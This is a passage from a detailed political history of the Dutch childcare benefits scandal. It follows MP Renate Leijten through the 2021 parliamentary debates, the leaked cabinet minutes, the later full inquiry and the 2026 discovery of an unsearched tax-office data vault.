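Leijten welcomed the resignation. "It is right that the government should step down," she said in DutchNews.nl's *Compensating duped parents is a priority, Rutte says, after cabinet resignation* (2021). She found it terrible that it had come to this and said the government should have put the injustice right long before. She said MPs now had to make sure parents received the quick and fair compensation that parliament wanted, because this cabinet had not delivered it. She also repeated her call for a full parliamentary inquiry. Her party agreed in *Resignation of the cabinet paves the way for a fairer Netherlands* (SP, 2021), calling the resignation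 "only the beginning" and crediting her with helping to bring the affair to light.

### Was it only a symbol?

The House debated the resignation and the committee's report together on 19 January. Each parliamentary group had ten minutes. SP leader Lilian Marijnissen spoke for her party, and Leijten attended.

Dijkhoff opened for the VVD. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*, he called the affair a catastrophe "of epic proportions" and said the report's contents made resignation the right decision. Marijnissen asked what had changed his mind. She said it could not have been the report, which was already out when he dismissed resignation on the radio.

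He admitted this. He said he had always understood why people wanted the cabinet to resign, but had put the fight against the coronavirus first. During the previous week he had come to think that the cabinet could resign and still fight the pandemic, partly because opposition parties had signalled that they would keep supporting its measures. He explained that he had used the word "symbolic" because a resignation would have had larger consequences if the report had come out a year earlier, whereas now the ministers would stay on as caretakers and the election date would not change. He had wondered whether the public would understand that.

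Marijnissen called this a bad story. She said no opposition party had ever suggested that the pandemic should stop being a priority, and the VVD had simply concluded that staying on now looked worse than leaving. Her explanation fits the timing better, because a caretaker cabinet's power to deal with emergencies was known before mid-January, whereas Asscher's departure was new. But she could not show what Dijkhoff was thinking, and both explanations could be true. The two hardly differed on the practical effects. According to AFP's *Dutch MPs Grill PM Over Child Benefits Scandal*, many observers also considered the resignation mainly symbolic.

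Geert Wilders, the leader of the PVV, focused on Rutte, who had led the government for ten years and chaired the ministerial committee on fraud. Wilders listed seven VVD politicians who had resigned over various affairs while "the big boss" stayed, and suggested, without offering evidence, that Wiebes might have left to protect Rutte. Dijkhoff replied that he was not a dog and had no boss. He said that the report did not blame one man and that replacing one or two people would not solve the problem. VVD members chose their leader, he said, and voters would judge him. Wilders pointed out that Rutte could also decide not to stand.

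Dijkhoff was right that the report spread the blame widely. But a finding that many people failed does not settle what any one of them should do, and Asscher had drawn a different conclusion about himself. The SP voted for a motion by Wilders asking Rutte to reflect on his political future, but the House rejected it on 26 January.

Rutte told the House that he took full responsibility. He also said that he had become directly involved only in the summer of 2019, when the seriousness of the affair became clear, "and that goes for everyone" (DutchNews.nl, *Mark Rutte attacked on all sides in childcare benefit scandal debate*, 2021). That date is close to the committee's, which found that he knew of the problems by May 2019. His claim about everyone else is much weaker, because Wiebes had learned from the Ombudsman in August 2017 how badly the tax office had treated the CAF 11 parents. Rutte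 accepted that his government's emphasis on fraud could have encouraged tax officials to be tougher, but he saw no clear link between its policy and the scandal. Rob Jetten, the group leader of D66, a party in Rutte's coalition, said that the prime minister still refused to admit "that his fingerprints are everywhere".

Marijnissen also pressed Dijkhoff on legal aid, which she said the VVD had cut so far that poorer people could not get justice. He answered that more money would only have helped the parents bring more cases and lose them all, because the courts were siding with the tax office. His reply is strong for cases that reached the Council of State before October 2019, but weaker for parents who never learned that they could object to the malice/gross negligence label, because a lawyer might have made a difference for them.

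### Carnival in Brabant

Farid Azarkan of Denk brought up ethnic profiling, which the committee had not investigated. He cited the Data Protection Authority's finding that in 2018 the tax office still held data on the dual nationality of 1.4 million people, four years after it should have stopped recording it. Dijkhoff condemned such profiling and explained how it can come to look justified. Officials check people with dual nationality, find some mistakes, conclude that they were right to look there, and look there again. They might have found just as many mistakes, he said, among people from the province of Brabant who celebrate carnival. He thought the danger was greatest when a self-learning system makes the selection and nobody checks it.

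To illustrate the error, suppose that one application in ten contains a mistake, whatever the applicant's nationality. Officials check 900 applications from people with dual nationality and 100 from everyone else, and find 90 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. A model trained only on the number of mistakes will direct still more checks at the first group, although both groups make mistakes at the same rate. Comparing the rates would expose the problem, but only if officials had also checked enough people they did not suspect.

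Eppo Bruins had given a similar warning in May 2020, but it now came from the largest governing party. Dijkhoff was describing a general risk and gave no evidence that the tax office's model had worked this way. He also allowed for an exception, saying that after the Bulgarian fraud he could well imagine extra checks on applicants from the countries concerned, as long as these were brief and followed a clear signal.

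The votes on 26 January reflected that reservation. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* records that the House, with the VVD's support, called for a public register of algorithms, a legal framework for their use by government agencies, and a broad check for discrimination and ethnic profiling. The House rejected a motion by Azarkan and Femke Merel van Kooten-Arissen, who had sat on the committee with Leijten, to ban the use of nationality or ethnicity in risk profiling for law enforcement. The SP and D66 supported the ban, while the VVD, CDA and ChristenUnie opposed it.

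The House also unanimously asked that laws include a hardship clause as a rule, something the cabinet had refused for benefits in 2004. In another unanimous vote, it asked the government to work out how to abolish the childcare allowance. Against the cabinet's advice, it adopted a motion by Wilders calling on the state to take over the victims' private debts, with ChristenUnie voting alongside the opposition.

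### The full inquiry Leijten had wanted

The SP's most important motion that month asked for a full parliamentary inquiry into services, enforcement and anti-fraud work across government agencies. *Motie van het lid Marijnissen c.s.* (Marijnissen, Klaver and colleagues, 2021) listed what the interrogation committee had not examined: unlawful selection by nationality, the pursuit of fraud outside the benefits department, the sharing of personal data with other authorities, and the House's own part as co-legislator. Leijten did not sign the motion, but she had demanded such an inquiry since May 2020, and the gaps it listed match the limits on her work on the committee.

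On 26 January the House adopted a motion by Gert-Jan Segers of ChristenUnie that declared the House jointly responsible for laws that had turned out harsh in practice. This was awkward for the SP, which had apparently supported the tightened benefits law. The party voted against the motion. Its vote was consistent with wanting an investigation before a verdict, but the voting record doesn't include its reasons.

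Marijnissen postponed her motion that day. She brought it back on 11 February, adding the aim of holding public hearings before the summer of 2022, and this time all four governing parties voted for it. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021) shows that the PVV and the far-right Forum voor Democratie did not support it, although the House of Representatives later described the vote as unanimous in *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service*. Two weeks after the vote, the House's governing board asked the home affairs committee to draft a plan for the inquiry.

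In *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (DutchNews.nl, 2021), Leijten said she hoped to learn what part nationality had played in the tax office's risk profiling, how the profiling had picked people out, and how officials had then treated them. The Data Protection Authority had established that the tax office had used nationality illegally, but nobody had yet been able to see these details. Leijten said the interrogation had dealt with what the people in charge knew and whether they could have stepped in, but "we haven't really looked under the bonnet". She said that the tax office had also targeted the poorest people, because they received the largest benefits, and that it no longer used this kind of profiling.

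This was more careful than her December remark that discrimination by income and home address was "evident", because she now separated what the authority had proved from what an inquiry still had to find out. Pieter Omtzigt told the same outlet that automated systems in government risked losing the human touch, and that no feedback reached the top of politics when a law was not working.

### The ministers' minutes

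In April 2021, while the parties were negotiating over a new government, RTL Nieuws reported on leaked cabinet minutes. Its report suggested that in 2019 ministers had kept information about the scandal from the House for political reasons. Leijten called for the minutes to be made public. "This is about trust," she told EenVandaag (2021), adding that the House owed it to the parents to deal with the matter properly. At first a majority of MPs wanted only a letter from the cabinet. On 26 April the cabinet released the minutes anyway, though only those it had already given to the interrogation committee.

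The dispute over information went back to a motion in which Omtzigt had asked for a complete account of who had taken which decisions in the CAF cases, when, and on what basis. Rutte defended the cabinet's handling of the motion in *Reikwijdte van artikel 68 Grondwet* (Ministerie van Algemene Zaken, 2021), a letter he signed on behalf of the whole cabinet, including Wopke Hoekstra. He denied any political motive for the incomplete account. He said the cabinet had not wanted to expose individual officials who could not defend themselves, since ministers answer to parliament, and that under a long-standing policy it did not normally give the House documents written for internal discussion. He added that the cabinet had told the House both reasons in November 2019.

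Esther Ouwehand of the Party for the Animals read the minutes differently. In the 29 April debate, as recorded by the Tweede Kamer, she said that Menno Snel had wanted to avoid talking about other citizens whom the tax office had wronged, and that Carola Schouten, a ChristenUnie minister, had agreed that the cabinet should not needlessly draw attention to the larger problem. If Ouwehand summarised the minutes fairly, Rutte's two reasons do not explain these remarks, because a rule that protects officials and internal papers does not justify playing down how many people the state had harmed.

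The minutes also recorded irritation with critical MPs from the governing parties. Rutte had reminded Helma Lodders, an MP for his own VVD, of the importance of coalition unity. Hoekstra said that he and Hugo de Jonge, another CDA minister, had spent much time and energy on "sensitising" Omtzigt, with limited success. Wilders took this to mean muzzling Omtzigt. In his letter, Rutte called it normal for ministers to discuss the views of individual MPs, since the cabinet needs support for its policies. This is true, but it does not answer the objection that ministers were trying to restrain MPs whose job was to check them.

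The passages about individual MPs that Azarkan, Wilders and Jetten brought up concerned Omtzigt and Lodders, not Leijten. She was an opposition MP, so ministers could not appeal to her for coalition unity, but she depended on both of them. Marijnissen recalled a day when Leijten heard from a parent whose car the authorities had seized on the road. Leijten took the story to Lodders and Omtzigt, and in that day's debate the House got forced recovery suspended. So the ministers had put pressure on the two coalition MPs whose help she needed to win a majority for acting on complaints to her hotline.

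Jetten challenged a remark Leijten had made on television that week. According to the Tweede Kamer, he quoted her as saying that she had never received the minutes, "only summaries". He said the committee's version ran to 31 pages and the full one to 37, but the contents were the same. He read out the passage on Omtzigt from both. The committee's copy already contained the "sensitising" and lacked only the ministers' names. Rutte's letter supports Jetten's account, stating that all members had received the full account of the discussions without names and that the chair and vice-chair had checked it against the originals.

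On this evidence Leijten's description was misleading, unless she meant that minutes are never a word-for-word record. The missing names mattered, because without them most of the committee could not tell which minister had said what. But Leijten had been able to read the substance before the cabinet fell, which weakens the suggestion that the April release exposed a wholly new scandal. Marijnissen answered that much of it was new to the SP, including how early on ministers had known that the problem was wider, and that the committee's remit had kept it from examining several of these subjects. She also noted that the words "discrimination" and "evictions" did not appear in the 37 pages. Jetten credited Leijten with working with Van Huffelen to open the compensation scheme to more parents.

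The SP also asked for the minutes of other meetings at which ministers had discussed the affair, but the governing parties saw no need for them before the full inquiry, and the request did not win a majority. After the debate the House voted by roll call, as recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen overige moties Bericht dat het kabinet informatie over de toeslagenaffaire*. A motion of no confidence in the entire cabinet, which Leijten supported, failed by 93 votes to 40. Two milder motions, which disapproved of the cabinet's way of working and of the remarks about Omtzigt, failed by 72 to 61. Rutte, Hoekstra and Sigrid Kaag of D66 had won seats in March and could hold them while serving as caretaker ministers, so they voted on their own conduct. The milder motions would have failed even without their votes. Omtzigt did not take part.

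The House then endorsed all the interrogation committee's findings by 133 votes to none, with Rutte voting in favour. The committee's members disagreed on what should follow from those findings. Four of the eight voted that day. Leijten supported both the no-confidence motion and the milder ones, while Tom van der Lee supported only the milder ones. Salima Belhaj and Jeroen van Wijngaarden, from two governing parties, supported none of these motions.

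## Follow-up debates and the unsearched files, July 2021 to 2026

On 7 July 2021 the House debated *Ongekend onrecht* again, and Leijten spoke first. She could now ask ministers in public whether they had given the committee everything it demanded, a question that had bothered her as a committee member.

### A label that cleared the backlog

The day before the debate, MPs received a study of the malice/gross negligence label by the government's audit service. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*, Leijten told the House that officials had labelled people as fraudsters to get through their piles of work. She said she could hardly get the words out.

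Van Huffelen, still the state secretary responsible for benefits, did not dispute the finding. In the second part of the debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*, she said that the tax office had used various threshold amounts for efficiency. Many staff who made the selection had too little training and no clear criteria, and nobody checked their work properly. Bart Snels added that for the other allowances, a debt of €5,000 had automatically led to the label. The tax office had since stopped using it.

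The committee had not known what became of the €3,000 threshold proposed in 2016, but the audit found that officials had used rules like it. The size of a debt is poor evidence of bad intent, especially here, because the all-or-nothing approach had inflated the debts. The hypothetical parent's €12,000 debt would have exceeded either threshold, although she had left only €300 unpaid.

Leijten reminded her colleagues that she had called the label a big problem in her 2019 black book, and said that at first no other MP had really been interested. She also recalled that on 22 June 2014 a mother named Kristel de Waal, who had to repay €150,000, had emailed the MPs who dealt with childcare for Labour, D66, the SP and GroenLinks. Leijten pointed out to the Speaker that she had been one of those MPs. About 50 parents told their stories at that time, including Kristie Rongen, the mother from Lelystad.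 The SP and GroenLinks asked written questions, but by Leijten's account the minister of Social Affairs answered them incompletely and offered to explain the rest in confidence.

That minister was Asscher, whose role the committee had already described. The new information was that MPs from four parties had heard of a six-figure demand five years before Snel understood what was wrong with CAF 11.

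### Contempt or bad design?

Leijten saw a pattern in which people were "totally crushed" in automated processes that had lost the human touch. She blamed the country's political and administrative leaders, whom she called the elite. She said they saw anyone who needed an allowance as a failure, therefore probably a profiteer, and therefore someone to check.

Rutte was furious. He called this complete nonsense, said he looked down on nobody, and told Leijten she had started to believe her own party's propaganda. She replied that she had never accused him of harming people on purpose, but was asking whether a certain view of people had shaped the system. Hoekstra had testified that the rules were very complicated even for highly educated people, yet, Leijten said, the ministerial anti-fraud committee had treated failure to cope with them as abuse.

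Later in the debate, Rutte warned that discriminatory mechanisms can enter laws and computer systems without anyone intending it. Sylvana Simons of the left-wing party BIJ1 asked whether the designers' assumptions were then the source of the bias. He said yes, but would not accept that the whole government worked this way. So he and Leijten did not differ much on how the bias arose. They disagreed over her claim about contempt. That claim is hard to test because it was aimed at an unnamed elite, and it was easier for Rutte to answer than her question about the system.

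She also said that in 2014 the anti-fraud committee under Rutte decided to share data on a large scale about people considered a risk, such as those on benefits. A paper prepared for that decision called nationality an indicator of fraud. She asked whether the government still held that view.

Rutte advised against another motion by Azarkan to ban the use of nationality in law enforcement risk profiling. He said police may need it to identify suspects or to find likely victims of human trafficking. But identifying someone is different from guessing whether her childcare claim is honest, and his examples don't justify using nationality for that.

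Snels wanted someone to check such systems from outside. He said the Data Protection Authority had one full-time post for supervising algorithms. Rutte was surprised and answered that the authority's budget had grown from €7.7 million in 2016 to €18.5 million in 2020, so it should be able to reassign some staff. He advised against Snels's motion on the subject and left any larger investment to the next cabinet.

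### What happened to the witnesses

Leijten complained that everyone who had testified under oath still held their posts. Hoekstra said this was factually wrong. His ministry had a new secretary-general, the tax office had a new director general, and benefits now had a director general of its own. He refused to discuss individuals further, saying that ministers answer to parliament and discuss officials' performance with them in private.

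Her complaint was too sweeping, but she then narrowed it. The same government had since hired Jaap Uijlenbroek, the director general who had to leave the tax office, to support an inquiry into migrant labour. Blankestijn had another job at the tax office. "That hurts," she said. She suggested that the government could stop rehiring people it had removed, which would not require the House to assess the performance of individual officials.

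She contrasted these men with an employee of the benefits department's objections unit. He had noticed that the tax office was leaving documents out of the CAF 11 court cases, and he added them to the files. According to Leijten, that allowed González Pérez to use them and win. The director general then opened a case against the employee for leaking. The House made Snel stop it in July 2019, and Van Huffelen reported that the tax office had apologised to the man that November.

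Azarkan asked why the government had spent €30,000 on preparing witnesses for their hearings. Van Huffelen said the sessions only helped people get used to testifying and did not steer what they said. Leijten was unconvinced. She said she did not know whether anyone had lied, but that the truth had not been told. Edgar Mulder of the PVV complained that prosecutors had not charged anyone, despite suspicions of perjury.

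The House voted the next day on a motion by Azarkan asking the government to acknowledge that its officials had broken several laws. Van Huffelen had opposed it. She agreed that the state had broken the law but wanted ministers, not their staff, to bear the blame. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Verslag parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021) records that the SP voted for the motion, which failed. The same disagreement about who should answer for officials' conduct arose again five years later over the data vault.

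### Papers the committee should have had

Leijten told the House that she seriously doubted the committee had received everything. It had demanded all papers related to the Palmen memorandum but never received an email about keeping the memorandum out of the archive.

Mulder read from that email, in which an official had asked colleagues on 5 June 2019 not to pass the memo on, writing "not" in capitals, and not to put it in the ministry's document system. MPs learned of this only in June 2021. Van Huffelen had explained that the request was meant to allow a clean reconstruction of events. Mulder thought this absurd, since the memo was then missing from the timelines and Donner never received it.

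The email is relevant to Leijten's claim in December 2020 that someone had deliberately filed the warnings away. Blankestijn had attributed the memo's disappearance to bad searching. That may be true of the later searches, but somebody had also asked for the memo to be kept out of the system. The accountants PwC were still investigating why.

The clearest case was a draft of Donner's report that the committee first received without Snel's margin notes. Van Huffelen initially said this was new to her. After checking, she confirmed that officials had found the annotated copy while comparing their delivery with a freedom of information request, and had sent it to the committee after Snel's hearing. She agreed that they should have delivered everything at once. Leijten said the notes were about Wiebes, and that the committee could have questioned both him and Snel more precisely if it had seen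 the notes in time.

The Ministry of Finance had supplied none of Hoekstra's text messages, whereas Social Affairs had handed over some of its own. Leijten knew that Hoekstra's messages existed because she had texted him about the affair herself. She said it was strange to sit on a committee that had demanded such material, know it existed, and not find it among the documents supplied.

Hoekstra answered largely by describing how his ministry handles freedom of information requests, in which a minister has almost no say. He said that officials judge what falls within a demand and what is relevant, that his ministry had made some 22,000 documents available, and that PwC was now going through his inbox. Someone may have judged that Leijten's messages fell outside the committee's limited power to demand papers, but Hoekstra did not say so. Van Huffelen answered in general terms that the ministry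 had supplied whatever it could find under great time pressure, that more might still turn up, and that nobody had deliberately withheld anything.

Leijten did not want the government itself to check whether the committee had received all the papers, because then, she said, everything would vanish into a black hole again. *Motie van de leden Leijten en Inge van Dijk* (Leijten and Van Dijk, 2021) asked the House's governing board to have the parliamentary lawyer check this by comparing the papers with other public documents. Inge van Dijk belonged to Hoekstra's party, the CDA. Rutte gave no opinion on the motion because it was addressed to the House.

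The proposed check could have caught cases like Snel's notes, where a fuller version had since come out, but not any of the millions of files that the government had neither given to the committee nor published.

### Leijten's departure and the full inquiry

Leijten kept pressing the government for two more years. In a debate on 23 May 2023 about how the government was carrying out the report, she and Marijnissen tabled a motion of no confidence, which failed. She left the House that July.

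The full parliamentary inquiry she had demanded since May 2020 therefore reported without her, in February 2024. Michiel van Nispen, an SP colleague, was chairing it by then. The committee concluded that parliament, the government and the courts had all been blind to people and to the law, and warned that it could happen again. Its findings thus covered the House's own part, which Snels had dropped from his motion in 2020. But this inquiry, too, had worked without the files in the data vault.

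### Sixty-four million documents

In the spring of 2026 the government informed the House that the tax office had rediscovered the vault, a closed data store. It held at least 64 million documents, which officials had not searched when they went through their files on the benefits scandal. When the European privacy rules took effect, the tax office found that it was recording too much personal data, and in 2019 it moved the surplus into the vault so that staff could sort it out later. In a July 2026 interview for NPO Radio 1's *Omtzigt over de achtergehouden documenten toeslagenschandaal*, Leijten compared the vault to a traffic island, a temporary place of safety.

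Nobody yet knew what was in most of the unsearched files. Officials had come across folders with names such as "fraud", "enforcement direction" and "Appelbloesem", according to *En maar blijven liegen*, an article on the Dutch opinion site Joop that relays RTL Nieuws reporting. Blankestijn and Asscher had both known of the De Appelbloesem case early on, so papers on it could change the interrogation committee's conclusions about who knew what and when.

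Still, the 64 million figure counts everything in the store, and most of it may have no bearing on the committee's work. The committee's demand for papers was narrow and would not have covered an ordinary case file, even one in a folder called "fraud". The full inquiry had a much broader scope, so it probably missed more relevant material. The government said only that some of the documents might have been relevant to one inquiry or the other.

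Officials' actions after finding the vault are better documented. They had known of problems with it since the middle of 2025, while the inspectorate that oversees government records was keeping the benefits department under extra supervision. In late September 2025 they discussed in their weekly meeting whether to tell the inspectorate. Joop, citing documents released under the Open Government Act, reported that the advice was to leave the vault out of a letter to the inspectorate and to telephone only once it was about to become public. The department also left the vault out of a later letter. The inspectorate learned of it in April 2026 and almost immediately began an exploratory investigation, which was due to run into 2027.

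According to Joop, the accountants BDO had already concluded in July 2026 that the silence was deliberate, but two state secretaries, Eelco Eerenberg and Sandra Palmen, had flatly denied it and maintained that officials had found the vault by chance. Palmen, whose 2017 advice had disappeared, was now a member of the government that had to explain another set of missing papers. The state secretaries' account of the discovery does not strictly conflict with BDO's conclusion, because officials could have found the vault by chance and then decided to keep quiet about it.

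The ministry later admitted that it should have told the inspectorate sooner. The inspectorate said that officials had no duty to report the find, though doing so would have been desirable. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* (2026) reports that the cabinet also said it regretted not informing the House earlier.

Some MPs wanted to know how BDO's report was produced. On 1 September the cabinet gave them confidential access to the drafts and the written comments BDO had received on them, according to 1848.nl's *Vertrouwelijke inzage versies BDO-rapport Datakluis* (2026). MPs could check whether the comments had softened the text, but because of the confidentiality they could not easily argue about it in public.

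### Forgotten or hidden?

Leijten did not believe that the tax office had forgotten the vault. She told NPO Radio 1 that people inside the office had always spoken up about it. She and Omtzigt, who had also left politics by then, thought there was enough reason for the Rijksrecherche, the police unit that investigates public officials, to open a case. Omtzigt said that the ministry had broken the Open Government Act and the constitutional duty to inform parliament, and had probably committed a crime by failing to hand over papers to a parliamentary inquiry. Leijten, slightly more cautious, hoped for a proper investigation into whether there had been criminal conduct.

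They also objected to the new investigation planned for September, because the Ministry of Finance had commissioned it. Leijten said that the subject of an investigation should not also commission it. Both preferred the House or the Ombudsman to lead it. She had made the same objection in 2021, when she wanted the parliamentary lawyer, not the government, to check the committee's papers.

In early September, parents and business owners filed a criminal complaint accusing officials of the ministry, the tax office and the benefits department of withholding or concealing evidence (Nieuws.nl, *Aangifte over datakluis*, 2026). Two days later, opposition parties in the House called for a criminal investigation (Nieuws.nl, *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis*, 2026).

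Eerenberg refused to file a complaint against his own staff while it was uncertain whether anyone had "wilfully" withheld documents from the two parliamentary committees. Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026) reports that he called such a complaint "an exceptionally heavy measure" in the debate of 10 September. BDO and a commission under the former MP Senna Maatoug would look further into what had happened.

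Intent is the central question, because the offence consists of deliberately withholding papers from an inquiry. The evidence from 2025 does not settle it, since keeping a find from the inspectorate is a different act from keeping files from a committee in 2020, and different people may have been responsible. If Leijten is right that colleagues raised the alarm internally, the dates matter, because a warning before the committee's deadline of September 2020 would be far more damaging than one from 2025.

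Eerenberg wanted proof of intent before involving the prosecutors, but an accountancy firm cannot search homes or compel suspects to answer, so it may never find such proof even if it exists. The parents' complaint partly avoided this problem, since prosecutors can act on it without him. In *Motie van het lid Van Eijk c.s*, Van Eijk and Grinwis (2026) proposed a middle course in which the results of the follow-up investigation would undergo a legal assessment that was as transparent and careful as possible.

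### The parents who were still waiting

While MPs argued about documents in July 2021, far more parents were asking for help than the government had planned for. Nearly 43,000 had come forward, 33,000 of them in the previous six months. Van Huffelen told the House that the government had paid almost 20,000 parents. Mulder said around €3 billion had been reserved up to 2025, part of which would go on officials' salaries.

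Everyone who applied was supposed to hear within six months whether the tax office considered them a victim. About 60% qualified. They received the €30,000, the government paused and later cancelled their debts, and their municipality offered further help. The full assessment of each family's case was a separate step and was already behind schedule. Officials had to gather a parent's file from about nineteen computer systems.

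Leijten gave an example of how this could go wrong even after the money had arrived. A woman in a debt restructuring scheme had emailed her that day. The woman had been awarded the €30,000 and had hoped to go on holiday, but the person managing her debts would not release the money because the government had not yet formally cancelled what she owed.

Near the end of that debate, Rutte said he hoped to be back in the chamber in five years, after the building's renovation. Leijten asked whether he also hoped they would no longer have to talk about the scandal by then. He said he did, but he feared that a remaining group of parents would still need help.

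Five years later, some parents had still not got their money back. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the government had also wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If each of them received the flat payment, it would have cost €600 million. Choosing speed made some errors of this kind unavoidable, because a quick first check followed by a fixed sum spares ruined families years of waiting but also lets through people whom the tax office had treated correctly. The state's poor records made it harder to distinguish these people from victims, and Leijten had argued in 2020 that parents should not suffer for gaps in those records. The cases that needed a full assessment remained the slowest, and the government was likely to miss its target of finishing in 2027.
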